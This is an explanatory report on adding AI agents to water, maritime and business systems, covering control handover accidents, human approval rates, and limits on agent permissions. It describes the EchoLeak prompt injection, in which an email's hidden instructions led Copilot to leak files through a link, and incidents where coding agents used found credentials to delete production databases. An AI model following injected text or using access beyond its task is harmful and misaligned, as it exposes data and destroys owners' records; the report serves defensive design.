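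The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The transfer had also centred the rudder, which he had been holding slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to turn left. The commanding officer ordered the crew to slow the ship. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept its speed for another 68 seconds, which sharpened the turn. Sailors at a backup station in the stern then took control with the rudder order set 33 degrees to the left. The crew regained proper control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

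The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) reports that steering was available the whole time. The console had an emergency override button, and pressing it would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* recounts that the helmsman thought the button would transfer steering to the stern. Pressing the button was a step in the emergency procedure, but the officer in charge of the watch skipped it because she was mistaken about which mode the steering was in.

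The crew usually ran the system in "backup manual" mode, which let any station take over steering on its own. The computer-assisted modes required two people at different stations to act before steering could move between them, so using backup manual removed a safeguard against the mistake the crew made. The commanding officer preferred backup manual because he believed it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too.

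Some of the sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. The commanding officer signed one sailor's qualification on the day he came aboard. Sailors could qualify without showing they could transfer control between stations, and the ship's written procedures did not explain how to do this. The senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand how to do it either. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

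The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. It asked that crews use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, that sailors demonstrate transfers of control before they qualify, and that the Navy write procedures for those transfers and for linking the throttles. The others covered rest, radio warnings and the use of a recognised design standard when modernising ship controls. The design standard matters because the board found that the touchscreen's design had made the crew's errors more likely, so better training would have solved only part of the problem.

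### The Aratere

The New Zealand ferry Aratere was about 26 years old when its operator, Interislander, replaced its steering controls because spare parts were becoming hard to find. Interislander kept the old autopilot. The ferry then completed 83 crossings in three weeks. On the evening of June 21, 2024, it left Picton with 48 people on board and ran aground about ten minutes later. Nobody was hurt. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026) reconstructs the accident almost second by second.

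A ferry master who was refamiliarising himself with the ship pressed the autopilot's "execute" button, expecting a 3-degree turn. The ferry had passed that turning point 36 seconds earlier, and the autopilot had moved on to the next turn, which was 34 degrees, so it steered the ferry towards the shore.

The master in command noticed the turn after 31 seconds and told the helmsman to take the wheel. The helmsman pressed the takeover button, but the autopilot kept control. Another officer pressed it with the same result, and the master failed to take control from a third console. He then put the engines full astern. The crew eventually moved the rudders with separate emergency levers, but the ferry was aground less than two minutes after the master noticed the turn.

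The old controls had let any console take over at any time. The new ones allowed this only if the rudder commands at the two consoles were within 2 degrees of each other, or if someone held the button at the wheel for five seconds. The crew knew neither rule, and the console gave no clear indication of why a takeover had failed. They normally lined up the controls before a handover, which is good practice, so their earlier handovers had mostly worked, although some crew members remembered one that had not. The 83 crossings had tested routine handovers but not an urgent one.

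Interislander had several chances to find the difference. The first project manager listed manufacturer training on the company's change form, but nobody followed this up, and the contract excluded on-site assistance. A contractor recommended a manual written for this ship, but nobody acted on that either. The training consisted of a "5-minute handover" from a technician to one master, who passed on what he had understood to others when he could. During sea trials, staff tested the equipment thoroughly but did not ask the crew to show that they could use all its functions.

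The company's change-management procedure exempted like-for-like replacements, much as OSHA exempts a replacement in kind, and the company regarded the new controls as one. They did match the old controls in function and engineering performance, but the comparison didn't cover how a person takes the wheel back from the autopilot.

The commission also criticised the crew's work on the bridge. Their roles were unclear, the briefing was inadequate, and the master in command was partly occupied with training his colleague. The commission judged that proper bridge procedures would very likely have prevented or caught the wrong turn, and that training on the takeover would very likely have let the crew correct it in time.

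It made no recommendations because Interislander had already obtained a manual for the ship, trained crews, revised its change procedure and brought in an outside firm to assess bridge teams. The controls changed only after another incident, in July 2025, when one rudder switched to manual steering while the other stayed on autopilot. The manufacturer then widened the tolerance from 2 degrees to 15 and added the system's status to the console screen.

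### How often people catch wrong AI output

An AI retrofit can give operators the new job of approving what the AI proposes. Requiring approval stops many bad actions, but experiments from 2026 suggest that people also let a large share through.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an AI agent doing office tasks. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but it had built the file from raw invoices that the user wanted kept private. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

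| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

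Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. The experiment was small and exploratory, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is large enough to take seriously when designing an approval screen. The design took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, so reviewers did not depend on the agent's own report.

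A larger experiment had similar results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones and 94.1% of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each. Some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. The 40.3% average therefore probably overstates how often people would miss something they cared about.

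Experts are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

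The same reliance helps when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than no advice did. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how bad its mistakes are. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check, and that adding the AI's explanation does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

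In a randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The notes of doctors who had its help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the doctors would have responded to a serious error.

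### Volume and time pressure

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up reviewing records of what agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often review succeeds.

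It is harder to say how quickly a reviewer's judgement declines as requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a person who receives five requests a day may protect a system better than one who receives 500, because the second will come to approve by habit. This is plausible, but the results come from a mathematical model of fatigue, not from observing people.

Yan's experiment suggests that giving people fewer decisions is not enough to stop them from approving overreaching actions. In one version, an AI model automatically allowed eight routine actions and left 10 decisions to people, who still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Other participants wrote their own rules in advance, which reduced their decisions to about 11, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. The sessions lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about an eight-hour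 shift.

### Approving 50 setpoint changes a day

At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, one person could approve the waterworks agent's 50 daily changes in 14 to 32 minutes. But their volunteers had everything they needed on one screen. Before approving each change, a waterworks operator should check the recent chlorine readings, any earlier change whose effect has not yet reached the analyser, and any maintenance note the agent relied on. If this takes five minutes each time, 50 approvals take over four hours a day, spread across the shifts.

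The company can turn this into an hourly limit. An operator who can spare 15 minutes an hour can judge three changes in that time. The agent's average of about two proposals an hour is within that limit, but after heavy rain it might propose six in an hour, just when the operator is busiest. The last requests in the queue would then be based on old readings. Each request should therefore expire after a set time and alert the operator when it does, because leaving the dose unchanged can also be unsafe.

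Errors would also be much rarer than in the experiments. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong, the works would receive a wrong one about every 20 days. Each of five operators sharing the work would see one about every 100 days, after approving roughly a thousand good ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, every second request was unsafe. Real operators would have much less reason to stay alert, so they may well catch a smaller share of the errors. A better model would make this problem worse, because its errors would be rarer still.

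Operators would also block between four and seven useful changes a day if they refused good proposals as often as the volunteers did.

It makes more sense to require approval only for the changes that need it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending unusual, irreversible or high-impact ones to people. Suppose 45 of the 50 changes are small adjustments within a narrow range. The operator could spend ten minutes on each of the other five. The limits on the 45 would have to be safe without anyone watching. The company would need to calculate separately how much numerical credit it can give to human review of the other five.

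The company should also measure how many bad proposals its operators catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests deliberately inserting some and counting how many the reviewers stop. At the waterworks, software would have to block these test proposals from reaching the controller even if an operator approved them. The company should run the test at normal workloads and at night, since a test on a quiet afternoon with an engineer watching would overstate how many the operators usually catch.

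The approval step cannot catch repairs that the agent omits. If the variant A agent leaves a failing pump off its list of repairs, the technician sees no draft to refuse, so somebody has to compare the list with the original alarms from time to time.

### Who has control, and how to take it back

Control was too easy to transfer on the McCain, where one station could take the steering without the other's agreement, and too hard to transfer on the Aratere. The two accidents suggest that an operator should always be able to take control from the agent with one action, whatever state the system is in, and that giving control to the agent should require a deliberate step and a confirmation.

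The Aratere's 2-degree rule was meant to prevent the rudder from swinging suddenly when control changed hands. The waterworks can avoid a similar jump in the dose by keeping the current setpoint when an operator takes over. But that setpoint may be the agent's mistake, so the operator also needs a button that restores a dose known to be safe. After a takeover, the controller should reject the agent's commands until someone hands control back. Otherwise the agent could overwrite the operator's dose at its next change.

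The control-room screen should always show who controls the dose, who last changed it and when. If the controller rejects a command, the screen should show the reason. Like the setpoint reading, this information has to come from the controller, not the agent.

Operators also need to stay able to do the job by hand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. The waterworks could switch the agent off one day a week. With three shifts a day and five operators, each would work about 31 manual shifts a year. The practice would also help them judge the agent's proposals, because someone who never sets a dose gradually loses the sense of what is reasonable. New operators should learn to set the dose themselves before they start approving the agent's changes.

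### Rehearse a failure before launch

Interislander's trials showed that the new equipment worked, but not that the crew could take control in a hurry. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX had a similar gap, since they left out the alarms that accompanied the real failure. The waterworks should rehearse the whole situation, using a simulator or a controller disconnected from the pump. It could include these cases:

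- The agent raises the dose too far and then loses its connection to the supplier.
- An operator and the agent change the dose within the same minute.
- The analyser fails and several alarms sound while the operator is on the phone.

The test should use ordinary operators, including those on the night shift, not the engineers who installed the agent. Each operator should have to say who is in control, take over and restore a safe dose without help. The time limit is how long badly dosed water takes to reach the first customer, minus the 40 minutes before the analyser can show the problem. If operators cannot do this in time, the company needs to change the controls or add automatic protection, because more training may not be enough.

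New Zealand's maritime rules require emergency steering drills at least every three months. Interislander had neither held nor planned one with the new controls when the Aratere ran aground. A waterworks could adopt the same interval, with an extra drill before any change to how operators take over.

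## Limit an agent added to enterprise software

Drills prepare operators to take over from a failing agent, but in business software the damage can be done before anyone notices. The owner therefore has to decide in advance how much an agent can do when it goes wrong. In 2012, an American broker lost money because it had not set such a limit on its software, which contained no AI.

### Knight Capital

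Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. Its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traced the problem to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

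The router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped when it should.

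In 2012 Knight changed the router so that its customers could join a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. They also meant to delete the old code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the program opened, seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

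Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.
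- The risk-monitoring screen did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.
- While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Most of Knight's checks came before the router, so they applied to only 212 valid orders. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. An automatic cap at the router's output would have limited the loss, whatever the cause.

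Knight had released the new code in stages over several days, which is normally good practice. But orders carrying the flag began only on August 1, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the first case under a rule on market access (SEC, 2013).

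### Why business software is exposed to agents

Knight's router could send unlimited orders, which did no harm as long as its code was correct. Much business software also has permissions it doesn't use, and an agent added to it may use them.

Some of this authority comes from permissions written for people. A purchasing clerk may be able to change any supplier's bank details, although the job requires only a few changes a week. The company grants this broad permission for convenience and because it trusts the clerk, but that trust does not extend to an agent using the same login.

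Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, often have even broader access. A company may give one account enough access for several connected programs and leave its token, which works like a password, valid for years. A conventional script runs only the commands in its code, so it leaves any extra permissions unused unless someone changes the code. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, so it might use any permission available to it.

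Programs usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which accepts commands without a screen. A deletion that a user may have to confirm on the screen happens at once through the API. An API may also accept a thousand changes in the time a person needs to make one, unless its designers limited the rate.

Many business records contain text written by outsiders, such as customers' emails, suppliers' invoices and job applicants' CVs. A strange sentence in an invoice matters little when only people and conventional programs read it, but a language model may treat it as an instruction.

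### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on that person's behalf. Suppose an accounts agent can read the payroll and send emails to suppliers. A supplier without access to the payroll could still obtain it by tricking the agent into emailing the file. Every permission check would succeed, because the agent is allowed both to read the file and to send the email.

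In their guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the example of a company that lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to change files. An employee asks the agent to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, the records of traffic into and out of the network. The employee does not have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them. Because the commands come from a trusted account, the records of what happened look legitimate, which can delay detection.

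Prompt injection can produce a confused deputy without any employee's involvement. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Programmers can reliably stop older injection attacks, which hid database commands in web forms, by forcing the input into a fixed format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that natural language has no such format. Filters catch some injected instructions, but an attacker can reword others to avoid detection. The owner should therefore assume that some will get through and limit what the agent can do when it follows one.

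One remedy is to let the agent use only the permissions of the person it is working for. This would have protected the firewall logs, but it does not stop an attacker whose text reaches the agent while it is helping an authorised person.

### Attacks from outside

Microsoft 365 Copilot had this weakness. It answers an employee's questions using their emails and files, and it can read only what that employee can read. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email, an attack they called EchoLeak.

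The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential files and follow the instructions. Its answer then included a link that carried confidential data, and the employee's software opened the link automatically. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links and a list of approved websites. It got past the list by using one of Microsoft's own services as a relay.

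The host software's designers had assumed that displaying an answer could not send data out of the company. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published their findings, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that the patches also let customers keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. EchoLeak is therefore evidence only that such theft is possible. It also shows that an agent can leak data even if its owner never gave it a tool for sending messages.

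The second attack involved ServiceNow, whose software handles requests to IT and other departments. Its customers could connect outside chat tools to a chatbot that followed only the paths a developer had written. ServiceNow later let AI agents work through the same interface. In October 2025 a researcher at AppOmni, a security firm, found that the new connections used the same secret for all customers and identified users by email address alone. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator.

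AppOmni reported that this weakness alone would have done little damage because the scripted chatbot had such limited abilities. But ServiceNow had also given its customers an example agent that could create records in any table. An outsider could use that agent to create an administrator account and then log in with that account. The interface, which had been reasonably safe with the old chatbot, became dangerous when a more powerful program used it.

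ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts within a week and removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni sells protection for this kind of software, so its claim to have found the most severe AI-driven vulnerability to date should be treated with some caution. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, the public vulnerability record, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which supports AppOmni's main point. An attacker would not have needed prompt injection, because the agent would have obeyed someone who appeared to be an administrator. Filtering the agent's input for suspicious text would not have fixed the weak login.

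### Errors by the agent itself

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by using a token it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

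PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Crane complains that every Railway token gave this much access and that there was no warning. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

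Railway's API carried out any authenticated command immediately, on the assumption that whoever sent it meant it. If the same deletion had been made on Railway's dashboard, the customer would have had 48 hours to undo it before it took effect. The agent used the API, so PocketOS did not get that delay.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The recent backups appeared to have been deleted with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old one and rebuilt later bookings from payment records and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere and eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

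Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The deletion is much stronger evidence that written rules are not enough.

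Amazon disputes how much an agent was to blame for another incident. In December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks spending on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's sources, whose account appears in GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

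Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured access role and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. It received no customer inquiries about the event. It also denies the Financial Times's report that a second incident affected AWS, saying that incident happened elsewhere in the company. But Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. It now requires a second person to review access to production systems, among other safeguards.

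The two sides disagree about blame, but both accounts point to excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have done the same damage. But unneeded permissions are more dangerous when an agent can reach them. When the PocketOS agent's credentials didn't work, it found another token, whereas a script would normally have stopped with an error.

An agent can also cause trouble in a system whose owner never installed it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that a customer used to book gym classes. The assistant made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The booking system evidently didn't fully enforce its rules and depended on customers to follow them. The agency's advice to online services includes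 scanning their software for vulnerabilities and authenticating users properly.

Newer models still make such errors. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

These cases became public because they were dramatic or because researchers looked for flaws, so they don't show how often agents fail. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. An owner can set limits without knowing the failure rate, because a limit on the damage works whether the cause is an attacker, a model or an employee.

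### The limits, in order

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, contains more than a hundred recommendations, arranged by the stages of designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent. The owner of an existing business system can start with seven limits. The order matters because the later ones are hard to enforce without the earlier ones.

The first is a separate identity. If an agent shares an employee's login, the records cannot show which of them made a change, and the owner cannot restrict or switch off one without the other. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing access to unregistered agents. They also prefer credentials that expire when the job is complete. A separate identity achieves little if the agent can find somebody else's credentials, as an agent did at PocketOS. Before starting the agent, the owner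 should remove stored passwords and tokens from every machine and folder it can reach.

The agent should start with read-only access, without the ability to send or publish, so that the owner can compare its proposals with what staff do before allowing it to change anything. In tests by the data-security company Cyberhaven, agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks that involved publishing, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and the simulated tasks may not be typical. Even so, the figure is high enough to be a reason not to give one agent both confidential files and the power to publish. If the agent also reads text from outsiders, an attacker can use that text to try to control what it discloses.

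When the agent needs write access, it should get it through narrow tools, which are functions it can call. For example, instead of general access to the accounts database, it could have one tool that creates a draft invoice for an existing customer. The agencies add that the system should check permission at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date. They also say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

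Old software can make narrow tools difficult to build. It may offer only two roles, such as user and administrator, and the agent may need one action that only administrators can perform. The integrator can put a small conventional program, called a gateway, between the agent and the old software. The gateway holds the administrator's password and accepts only a short list of requests. It has more authority than the agent, and an attacker might try to trick it too. But it is harder to trick because it accepts only fixed fields, such as a customer number and an amount, and never interprets free text.

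Capping the amount and frequency of an agent's requests limits the damage it can do through a narrow tool. If an agent can refund customers up to $50 each, 1,000 mistaken refunds in an hour could cost the company up to $50,000. Adding a cap of 40 refunds a day reduces the worst daily loss to $2,000. Conventional software has to enforce the cap at the last point before the money leaves, where Knight had no effective control. The agencies recommend rate limits mainly to control agents' use of computing resources and to interrupt long-running tasks, but the same mechanism can protect money and records. When the agent reaches a cap, it should stop and alert someone, because if its requests wait in a queue, the same mistakes will go through the next morning.

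Wherever possible, the owner should also make the agent's actions reversible. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a message to a person's phone. Railway chose to delay deletions instead. With a delay, existing scripts keep working and nobody has to approve routine deletions, but it helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A confirmation can stop the action beforehand, though people who approve many requests let bad ones through. For rare and serious deletions, an owner can use both. Software can also delay payments and emails before releasing them. Once they are sent, the company can only ask the recipient for help.

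Backups protect against errors that the other limits miss, but only if no credential available to the agent can delete both the data and the copy. They therefore need a separate account and location. Staff should regularly restore a backup to a spare machine, check that it is complete and time the process. The agencies recommend being able to return to an earlier version of the agent, which can stop further errors but won't restore deleted records. They would also deny agents write access to logs, which investigators need after a failure.

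The last step is a staged release. The agencies advise starting with little access and autonomy, expanding them as evidence accumulates and reducing them after failures. Each stage must include the conditions most likely to cause trouble, because an agent that works in one office during a quiet week may still fail at the end of the financial year. Engineers should also rehearse removing the agent, since Knight's attempt to remove its new code increased its losses.

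### What the limits cost in usefulness

Beyond these seven limits, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until the standards mature. They do not estimate how much work this would leave undone.

Many tasks that companies most want to automate involve sensitive data. An assistant like Copilot is useful because it can read private emails and files. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. A company that followed the agencies' advice literally would have to give up such an assistant. The advice is sound for a first project, when the owner hasn't yet seen how the agent fails, but it is harder to defend as a permanent rule for a company that has tested the limits on its agent and can show how small the worst loss would be.

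Some limits also hinder the agent's work much more than others. A separate account and protected backups take work to set up but do not prevent the agent from doing anything useful. Narrow tools make the agent less flexible, because every new task needs a new tool. Caps interfere most on the busiest days, which may be when the agent is most useful.

Keeping outside text away from the agent can reduce its usefulness more than the other limits do. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot might miss relevant information if it ignored outside emails, and a customer-service agent that could not read customers' messages would be useless. A company can often avoid this loss by dividing the work between agents. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. For example, one agent could read a customer's email and produce only a product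 number and a quantity, which conventional software would check before a second agent used them. An attacker might still cause an order for the wrong quantity, but could not pass instructions to the second agent through those two fields.

Owners can measure how much the limits disrupt legitimate work by reviewing refused requests. Suppose a cap blocks 20 refunds in a month and staff later approve 18 of them. The company can weigh the delay for those 18 customers against the loss the cap prevents, and raise the cap if the delay matters more. It should not let the agent decide whether to raise the cap.

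### The limits on variant A

The waterworks agent in variant A reads alarms and drafts work orders in the maintenance software. With invented figures, the company could limit it as follows:

| Limit | Setting for variant A |
|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account in the maintenance software. It reads a copy of the alarm list, so it needs no account on the control system. |
| Read before write | For the first four weeks, it writes its drafts to a separate file, and supervisors compare them with their own work orders. |
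| Narrow tools | It can read alarms, read a machine's repair history and create a draft. It cannot approve, close or delete an order, buy parts or send messages. |
| Caps | It can create 40 drafts a day and have only one open draft for each fault. |
| Reversible actions | Every draft carries the agent's name and the date, so a supervisor can withdraw a whole day's drafts at once. |
| Backups | A separate account copies the maintenance records every night to a place the agent cannot reach. Staff test a restoration every three months. |
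| Staged release | The agent starts with one of the six pumping stations. The trial includes a replay of the alarms from an old storm. |

The maintenance software may not have a role this narrow. If its only suitable role also allows users to close orders and delete equipment records, the company needs a gateway that offers the agent only three functions. The gateway should fill in the agent's name and the date itself, so that the agent cannot create a draft that appears to come from a supervisor.

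The cap protects the technicians' time. If an agent that normally writes 12 drafts a day got stuck and wrote one every minute, it would produce 1,440 in a day without a cap. At three minutes each, staff would need 72 hours to sort through them, and a genuine repair could easily get lost. With the cap of 40, they would need two hours. A severe storm could cause more than 40 genuine faults, so a supervisor should be able to raise the cap for a day. The original alarms must stay visible so that a capped or broken agent does not hide a fault.

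The limits on writing don't stop the agent from leaving a failing pump off its list, perhaps because a contractor's note in the repair history calls the vibration normal. The agent needs that history to write useful drafts, so removing all outside text would make it much less useful. But a small conventional program can check the drafts against the original alarms every day and list any alarm that has no draft, much as Knight could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. A supervisor then decides whether the agent was right to leave out each draft.

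The limits make variant A only slightly less useful, because the company wanted the agent to write drafts. Approving 12 drafts a day at two minutes each takes a supervisor 24 minutes. The agent also cannot follow up with a late contractor or close a duplicate order, so somebody has to do those tasks by hand.

After a few good months, a manager might let the agent start closing duplicates and later ordering cheap parts. The company should require a second person to review every new permission, as Amazon now does for access to its production systems. Letting the agent change the chlorine dose would turn variant A into variant B, which needs its own safety analysis because no backup can reverse a bad dose once it has reached customers' taps.

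## Protect physical equipment from an AI's errors

Variant B needs protection that works before a wrong dose reaches the town. The waterworks company could try to show that the agent almost never sets a harmful dose, or it could add simpler safeguards that keep the water safe when the agent is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argue for safe use. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside while it runs. They expect extra training and better prompts to leave a huge number of rare defects. They admit that the outside check may need AI too, for example when the task is to recognise what is in a camera image.

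The agent's reliability still matters, because every safeguard sometimes fails, and an agent that makes more mistakes will sooner make one when a safeguard has failed. But a company that relies on safeguards to protect its equipment needs better evidence about them than about the agent. This evidence can be easier to get. A small waterworks can test a relay until it knows how often the relay sticks, but it has no comparable way to examine a supplier's model.

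### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank controls by how little they depend on people, or on complicated equipment, behaving well. McDermid and colleagues apply such a hierarchy of risk controls to AI. At the waterworks it could look like this, with the most dependable controls at the top:

- Remove the hazard. The company stays with variant A, or fits a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine.
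- Shrink the hazard. The agent may change the dose only in small steps and within a narrow range.
- Add automatic safeguards. A separate device shuts off the water if the chlorine is too high or too low.
- Warn people. An alarm sounds and an operator responds.
- Rely on procedures. An operator approves each change.

The small pump is a better safeguard than an approval step because it works even when nobody is monitoring it. It prevents only overdosing, so the company still needs another safeguard against underdosing. An approval step needs no new hardware, but it comes last on the list, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to depend on it alone.

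McDermid and colleagues' examples of a drone and of AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show the limits of safeguards outside the AI. A simple device can track a drone's position and height, and land the drone or cut its motors if it leaves a permitted area. If nobody is inside that area, the device protects people whatever the AI does, and engineers don't need to know why the AI flew the wrong way.

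Safety is much harder to assure in sepsis treatment, where an AI might recommend the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Too much or too little can harm the patient, and the right dose changes from hour to hour. A conventional limit can block an extreme dose or a sudden jump, but it cannot detect that an ordinary-looking dose is wrong for this patient. Withholding treatment is not a safe fallback either, so the patient's safety depends on the quality of the recommendation and on the doctor who judges it.

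The chlorine dose lies between these cases. On most days a fairly wide range of doses is safe, and simple instruments can measure the result, so outside safeguards can provide most of the protection. After a storm the safe range narrows and moves, and the problem becomes more like sepsis.

### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers have made the outside safeguard a standard design, called run-time assurance. It means checking a system's behaviour while it operates and stepping in before it becomes unsafe, instead of proving in advance that every part is correct. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture.

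According to *Certified Control* (2021), a Simplex system runs two controllers in parallel. One gives high performance and may use technology that is hard to verify, such as a neural network. The other is conservative and meticulously developed. The designer defines a safe region, which is the set of states in which no accident is happening. A smaller recovery region inside it contains the states from which the conservative controller can always keep the system safe. A monitor must switch control to the conservative controller before the system leaves the recovery region.

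For example, a vehicle approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If the monitor and switch take half a second to react, the vehicle travels another 10 metres, so the monitor must act when the vehicle is at least 50 metres from the wall. At 45 metres, the vehicle is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but it has already left the recovery region.

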